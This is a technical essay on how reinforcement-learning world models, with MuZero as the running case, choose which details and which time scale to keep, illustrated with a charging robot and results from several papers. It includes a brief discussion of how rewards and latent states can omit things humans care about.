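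A model can be partial in two ways. It can cover fewer situations, like the robot arm's model, or describe every situation in less detail, like the model that ignores the light. Varied tasks discourage both kinds of omission, but only for the situations and details that the tasks involve. A general-purpose household robot would probably need to model far more than MuZero does for one Atari game, but still much less than everything its cameras record.

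### Is it a model that the agent uses?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could be a giant table that lists an action for every goal and every history. If the table is good enough, the procedure, which runs outside the agent, can compute the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. But the agent itself never predicts a next state or looks ahead.

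Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network of practical size that handled all of them would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and stored transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This makes it likely, though it does not prove, that a sufficiently general agent contains something like a usable model. To test this, researchers would have to change the network's internal states and check whether its choices change as the supposed model predicts.

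The agents in the theorem must have nearly complete information about the transitions, but they might not use it as a model. MuZero does use its model, because its search runs on it, but training on one reward does little to make that model complete. Evidence that general agents contain world models is therefore weak evidence about what a reward-trained planner's model contains.

### What the reward leaves out

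People often care about things that a reward doesn't measure. Suppose the robot's light is connected to a motion sensor and turns red when someone is crossing the room. If the robot switches place while the light is red, it gets in that person's way. The original reward counts only time near the charger, so training on it gives the robot no incentive to wait and doesn't require its model to represent the light.

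These are separate problems, and correcting the reward fixes only the first. Suppose the owner adds a penalty of 5 for switching on red. A robot that sees the light will wait until it turns blue before going to the charger. Its average value when it starts far away is 8.18, and it never gets in anyone's way. A robot with the position-only model can learn only that switching brings an average penalty of 2.5. Its best choice is still to go to the charger at once, which gives an average value of 6.5 but puts it in someone's way half the time. It needs a new encoder and a new model before the penalty can change its behaviour.

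This conclusion follows from the definitions in this small world, but it is an inference for large trained networks. MuZero's loss doesn't penalise irrelevant detail, so a network might happen to keep information about the light. It will also keep some of the things people care about because they affect the reward, but nothing in the training ensures this.

This matters more when a method is better at removing distractors. Freed and colleagues motivate their method with a self-driving car, which has to model traffic signals but can ignore the leaves on nearby trees. If the reward counted only journey time and collisions, splashing pedestrians would be as irrelevant as the leaves. This too is an inference, since the distractors in their experiments were things nobody needed the agent to notice.

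Zhu notes that designing a reward is an engineering problem in its own right, and that a robot's reward may include safety along with speed and energy use. Including a concern in the reward from the beginning encourages the agent to act on it and the model to represent it. An engineer who is unsure how much weight to give a concern could still train the model to predict it, as an extra target that doesn't affect the agent's choices. Vakalis's results suggest that each independent extra target can add information to the latent state, but the engineer still has to think of the concern in advance.

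A generative world model requires less of that foresight. It would represent the light because the light is visible, so the owner could add the penalty later without retraining the encoder. But it can still fail to represent small objects, and it doesn't solve the first problem, because a planner that maximises the original reward will ignore the person crossing the room however well its model predicts them.

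Omissions from the latent state also make an agent harder to supervise. If the latent state doesn't contain the light, no decoder can recover it, so a person inspecting the robot's plan would see nothing wrong. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to check whether plans are safe, but their guarantee covers only agents competent at goals involving the states in question. A robot trained only to reach its charger never had to pursue a goal involving the light, so its choices may carry no information about when someone is crossing the room.

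## What else must be fixed: the cost of detail and the time scale

A robot can earn an average reward of 9.5 whether it models both its position and the light or only its position, so we can't use reward to choose between the two models. We can't use value equivalence either, because the true model always satisfies its conditions. We can favor a coarse model only if something besides reward penalizes detail.

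### A price for each distinction

The simplest charge is a flat price for everything the model includes. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use one to study how people simplify a problem before solving it. They define the value of a representation $c$ as

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the plan that looks best in the simplified problem, $U$ is what that plan earns in the real one, and $|c|$ is the number of elements in the representation.

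The robot has two distinctions it could keep, near or far and red or blue. Suppose each costs $\kappa$.

| What the robot keeps | Average value | Value after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Position and light | 9.5 | $9.5 - 2\kappa$ |
| Position only | 9.5 | $9.5 - \kappa$ |
| Light only | 5 | $5 - \kappa$ |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |

With any penalty on detail above zero, the robot stops distinguishing the colour of the light. It keeps track of its position until the penalty reaches 4.5, and above that it does better with no distinctions at all. A bonus for red light, whether 0.01 or 5, doesn't change which distinctions the robot keeps, because it adds the same amount to every row. The rule therefore avoids a fault of reward prediction, which favours colour over position when the bonus is large.

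But to set the penalty for detail, an engineer needs to know the scale of the rewards and roughly how long the robot will run. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the penalty at which dropping the position becomes worthwhile from 4.5 to 9. With the original rewards, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises that threshold to 49.5.

The right level of detail also depends on the range of tasks. Suppose the robot spends half its time on the charger task and half on the task that gives a reward of 1 for switching on red and −1 for switching on blue, and always knows which task it has. It should keep both distinctions if the cost of detail is below 2.25, only the light distinction if the cost is between 2.25 and 2.5, and neither if it is above 2.5.

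### Whether people simplify in this way

Ho and colleagues tested their formula on people moving a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had a start, a goal, fixed walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles. The model subtracts 1 for every step and 1 for every obstacle in the representation, so an obstacle is worth including only if doing so saves more than about one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings were generally higher for the obstacles that the model predicted people would include. Because people might just notice whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. After each maze, 78 people saw two locations and had to say which one had contained an obstacle. The model predicted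 both their accuracy and their confidence.

Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One group looked at the mazes for as long as the planners did while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed markers along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to hover over obstacles with a mouse to reveal them, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long. Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten alternative explanations, such as distance from the path and ordinary search. For all nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis reduced the fit the most or second most.

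This is good evidence that people attend to what a plan depends on, but weaker evidence that they strike the best possible balance, since attention could follow relevance without matching the formula's exact penalty for detail. The formula also doesn't explain how anyone finds a good simplification. To get their predictions, Ho and colleagues planned with every subset of the obstacles (128 subsets for a maze with seven) and tested each plan in the real maze, which is far more work than solving the maze once. They present the formula as a standard for judging representations and don't specify the mental process people use to form them.

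### The length of a code

A learning agent can't calculate $U$ for each candidate, because it doesn't know the real environment. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a charge that an agent can compute from its own experience. Let $\Phi$ be a map from histories to states. Its cost is

$$\text{Cost}(\Phi) = \text{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \text{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \text{CL}(\Phi)$$

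CL is a code length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. A sequence of $n$ independent symbols of $m$ kinds takes about $nH + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit per symbol for a fair coin and 0 for a sequence that never varies, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record how often each symbol occurs. The agent doesn't have to encode its observations, so a detail adds to the code length only if $\Phi$ puts it in the state.

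Suppose the robot has acted at random for 1,000 steps. Leaving out the small charge for $\Phi$ itself, the code lengths in bits are:

| What the robot keeps | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and light | 1,084 | 16 | 1,100 |
| Position only | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Light only | 1,016 | 1,009 | 2,025 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1,005 | 1,005 |

Encoding the position takes almost no bits, because the position follows from the robot's actions, and including it makes the rewards predictable. The light takes one bit per step to encode and predicts nothing. Hutter's rule therefore selects the two-position model by a wide margin, without anyone having to choose how heavily to penalize detail.

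The amount of detail it selects depends on how much data the agent has. In Hutter's example, each observation is a coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is the current observation plus twice the previous one. The agent must decide how many recent observations to remember.

| Observations remembered | Code length after 20 steps | Code length after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 53 | 2,036 |
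| 2 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 73 | 1,279 |

Two observations determine the reward exactly, and with enough data the rule selects a model that uses both. After only 20 steps, a model with no memory still scores better under the rule.

One weakness of the rule is that it counts the bits needed to encode the rewards, however small the rewards are. Suppose the light alternates between red and blue, and red adds 0.01 to the reward. Modelling the colour then cuts the total code length after 1,000 steps from about 1,040 bits to 130, so the colour stays in the model even though no decision depends on it. Hutter considered encoding the rewards only approximately, but the planning methods in the paper require exact rewards.

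Hutter also suspected that the rule penalises large state spaces too heavily, since the agent cares about rewards and needs states only to predict them. A revised version encodes only the rewards and adds $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each number in the model. With the original random light and no bonus, this reduces the extra bits for modelling the colour from about 1,075 to about 100. Hutter left open whether the revised rule is right and how to search efficiently for the best $\Phi$.

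### What the agent has yet to learn

Arumugam and Van Roy charge for information that the agent still has to acquire. Their agent begins with a probability for each environment it might be in. Instead of trying to identify the true environment $M^*$, it aims for a simplified model $\tilde M$ that solves

$$\min\; I(M^*; \tilde M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(M^*, \tilde M)\big] \leq D$$

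$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much information $\tilde M$ contains about $M^*$. The distortion $d$ is the largest squared error in any Bellman update for the chosen policies and functions, and $D$ is the error the designer will tolerate. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with such trade-offs, comes from the study of lossy compression.

Before each episode, the agent works out the best simplification given its current beliefs. It then draws one plausible environment from those beliefs, simplifies it, follows the best policy for the simplified environment, and updates its beliefs based on what happens.

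The main theorem bounds the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an optimal agent. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{expected regret} \leq \sqrt{\bar\Gamma K\, \mathcal{R}(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(D)$ is the smallest amount of information that meets the tolerance at the start. $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much squared regret the agent suffers in an episode for each unit of information it gains. The square-root term is the price of learning, and the other term is the price of aiming for a simplified model.

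Suppose $H = 10$ and $\bar\Gamma = 100$, and that an exact model requires 10,000 units of information, while a simplified one with $D = 0.0001$ requires 100. The bound is $1{,}000\sqrt{K}$ for the exact model and $100\sqrt{K} + 0.2K$ for the simplified one. The simplified model has the better guarantee for about the first 20 million episodes. After that the exact model does, because the error from simplifying adds 0.2 to the bound every episode.

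A designer can instead fix the agent's capacity and accept the smallest error that capacity allows. Reward does not determine the tolerance or the capacity, so the designer has to choose one.

The choice of distortion also affects what the robot must learn. The theorem requires $d$ to cover every deterministic policy, including those that respond to the light, so a robot with zero tolerance must learn how the light behaves. Arumugam and Van Roy also analyse a distortion that compares only optimal action values. With zero tolerance, the simplified model then carries no information about the environment beyond those values, which in the robot's world don't depend on the light. For small finite environments, this distortion improves the regret bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{|S|/H}$, or 10 for 10,000 states and episodes of 100 steps.

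These guarantees assume that a finite $\bar\Gamma$ exists. Arumugam and Van Roy leave that question to later work, along with how to compute the simplification in large problems. The simplified model also keeps all the original states, so the light remains part of the state even if the robot doesn't learn how it changes. They sketch an extension that merges states, but only conjecture its regret bound. The penalty for detail also applies only to learning, so a robot that already knew how the light behaved would face no penalty for modeling it.

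### Compressing states and actions together

Rosas puts the charge on the abstraction itself. If $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are the abstract state and action, the objective is to minimise

$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\,\bar\Delta$$

The two information terms measure how much information the abstract state and the abstract action carry about the real ones. $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance, usually in a bisimulation metric, between each state-action pair and the one that stands in for it. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows that $1/\beta$ is the penalty on each bit of state information. $\lambda$ sets the penalty on action information relative to state information. The rule for refining an abstraction once learning error falls below abstraction error gradually raises $\beta$, which lowers the penalty on detail.

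Rosas tested this on three small tasks: crossing four rooms, driving a taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the effective share of state-action pairs that remained when the agent first performed optimally.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact merging of states and actions | Rosas's method | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
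| Four rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Exact bisimulation of states alone achieved no compression in any of the three tasks. The last two columns show where the savings came from. In the taxi task, most of the compression was in the actions, because position matters throughout but picking up and dropping off are useful only in a few places. In a fourth task, an agent had to keep a ring of computers running. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to stay within 1% of the best performance.

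The method has so far worked only on problems small enough to list every state, and the exact metric requires the transition probabilities. Like the metric, the method is also sensitive to rewards that don't affect decisions. If a red light added 20 to the robot's reward, the two colours would be 20 apart and the two positions at most 10 apart. An agent with room for only one distinction could then keep the colour, but Ho and colleagues' formula would still select the position.

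### Does limited capacity already charge for detail?

MuZero does not explicitly penalise detail in its model, but its networks are finite and its loss penalises large weights. Either could in principle favour a coarse model.

When a latent state has a fixed capacity, extra detail carries no penalty until that capacity runs out. The robot's latent state can keep both the light and the position if it has room for them. If there is room for only one, a good training signal should remove the light. In Atari, MuZero's latent state probably has room to spare.

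The weight penalty applies to every weight, even when the model has room to spare. Suppose one weight carries the light's colour into the latent state, but no prediction uses the colour. Then only the penalty acts on that weight, and each update multiplies it by $1 - 2\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $c = 0.0001$, the weight takes about 69,000 updates to halve. It never quite reaches zero, and a later layer could still magnify what remains of the colour signal, so the penalty reduces the size of the signal without reducing the number of distinctions in the latent state.

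The evidence that limited capacity leads a model to a good abstraction is mixed. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, value equivalence helped the most restricted models most. But MuZero's predictions in *Chaser* lost the player's position, and Ni and colleagues' value-only agent handled distractors worst. Limited networks do lose information, but they don't reliably lose the information that is irrelevant to reward.

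Rosas notes that other researchers have found that deep networks are biased towards simple functions, and proposes measuring how much state and action information a network retains as it trains. Taking these measurements on MuZero would test the idea more directly. A network biased towards simple functions could still keep the wrong details, since a conspicuous irrelevant feature may be easier to compute than a subtle relevant one.

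### The length of a step

These penalties determine which details a model keeps at each moment, but a model also needs a time scale. Although Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero to predict only what planning needs, its dynamics function always advances by one primitive action, the smallest action the environment accepts. In Atari, engineers usually make each action last four frames, so they choose the time scale before training starts.

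The standard way to plan over longer periods is with options. An option consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop, such as "walk down the corridor until you reach the charger". An option's model predicts the total discounted reward until it stops, $r(s,o)$, and where it stops:

$$p(s'|s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

Because $p$ already includes the discount, a planner can treat options and single actions alike:

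$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_o \Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,o)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Suppose the charger is ten moves away and being there is worth 10. The option of walking to it has a reward of 0 on the way and $p = 0.9^{10} = 0.35$, so a single update gives the starting point its correct value of about 3.5. With single moves, it takes ten updates for the charger's value to reach the starting point.

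Options also add computation to planning. A planner with four actions and one option makes five predictions at each state instead of four. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an option as useful only if it has the highest estimated value among the available actions and options in at least one state.

### Options that take reward into account

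Agents usually discover options by solving smaller tasks, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Most such subtasks ignore the original reward. Sutton and colleagues propose subtasks in which the agent keeps collecting that reward and also receives a value for where it stops:

$$z^i(s) = \sum_j w_j x_j(s) + (\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

The $x_j$ are features of the state, and the sum is the ordinary estimate of the state's value. The other term is a bonus for stopping in states where feature $i$ is high. The bonus depends on $\bar w^i$, one of the highest values that the feature's weight $w_i$ takes over time.

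Sutton and colleagues' main illustration is a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room, but the direct route to the hallway crosses an area where each step gives a reward of −1. A shortest-path option goes through that area, while a reward-respecting option goes around it. Compared with planning with single actions alone, adding the reward-respecting option let the planner find the value of the starting point much faster, while adding the shortest-path option slowed it down. In tests on a larger grid with random outcomes, they found reward-respecting options more useful for planning than three other kinds, including shortest-path ones.

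Reward doesn't fully determine these options either. With a bonus weight of 100, the hallway option took the shortest path through the costly area. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fast at first but slower in the long run. Someone also has to supply the features, so the method needs a state abstraction before it can choose a time scale. Sutton and colleagues add that a subtask is worthwhile only if its feature's contribution to value changes over time. Otherwise, the agent could learn that contribution once and stop planning for it. The case for these options therefore depends on the agent having to replan as its value estimates change.

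### OptionZero

*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets a version of MuZero discover its own options, which here are fixed sequences of actions. For each latent state, the prediction function also predicts the longest sequence that the agent would follow with probability above 0.5. If each action has a probability of 0.8, for example, three actions have a combined probability of 0.51 and four have 0.41, so the option has length three. The dynamics function takes the whole option and returns its total discounted reward and the latent state at the end, without computing the states in between.

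They tested maximum lengths of 1, 3 and 6 on 26 Atari games. A maximum of 1 is the same as MuZero.

| Maximum length | Mean score | Median score | Games better than MuZero | Average search depth, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 923% | 328% | – | 14.5 |
| 3 | 1,054% | 392% | 20 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 1,026% | 330% | 17 | 24.9 |

Two games, *James Bond* and *Up 'n Down*, account for about two thirds of the mean gain at length 3, so the improvement was less general than the mean suggests. The median also rose, but almost all of that rise disappeared when options could be six actions long. In *Bank Heist*, scores fell as options got longer, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting the results of many different action sequences.

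Even with options available, the agents chose single actions more than 60% of the time, and about three quarters of the options they used repeated one action. In *Freeway*, a common option was to keep moving up. The agent therefore adjusts its time scale to the situation, but only up to a maximum that the engineers set. The threshold is also fixed, at 0.5, and it selects sequences that the agent is likely to follow, whether or not a longer step makes the model simpler.

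The time scale can also affect which states a model has to distinguish. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 9 immediately from state A, or 10 one step later from state B. A model that predicts one step at a time must separate the two states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a model that always predicts the discounted total over two steps gets $9$ from A and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from B, so it can merge them. OptionZero still trains on single actions as well as options, so it is less able to merge such states.
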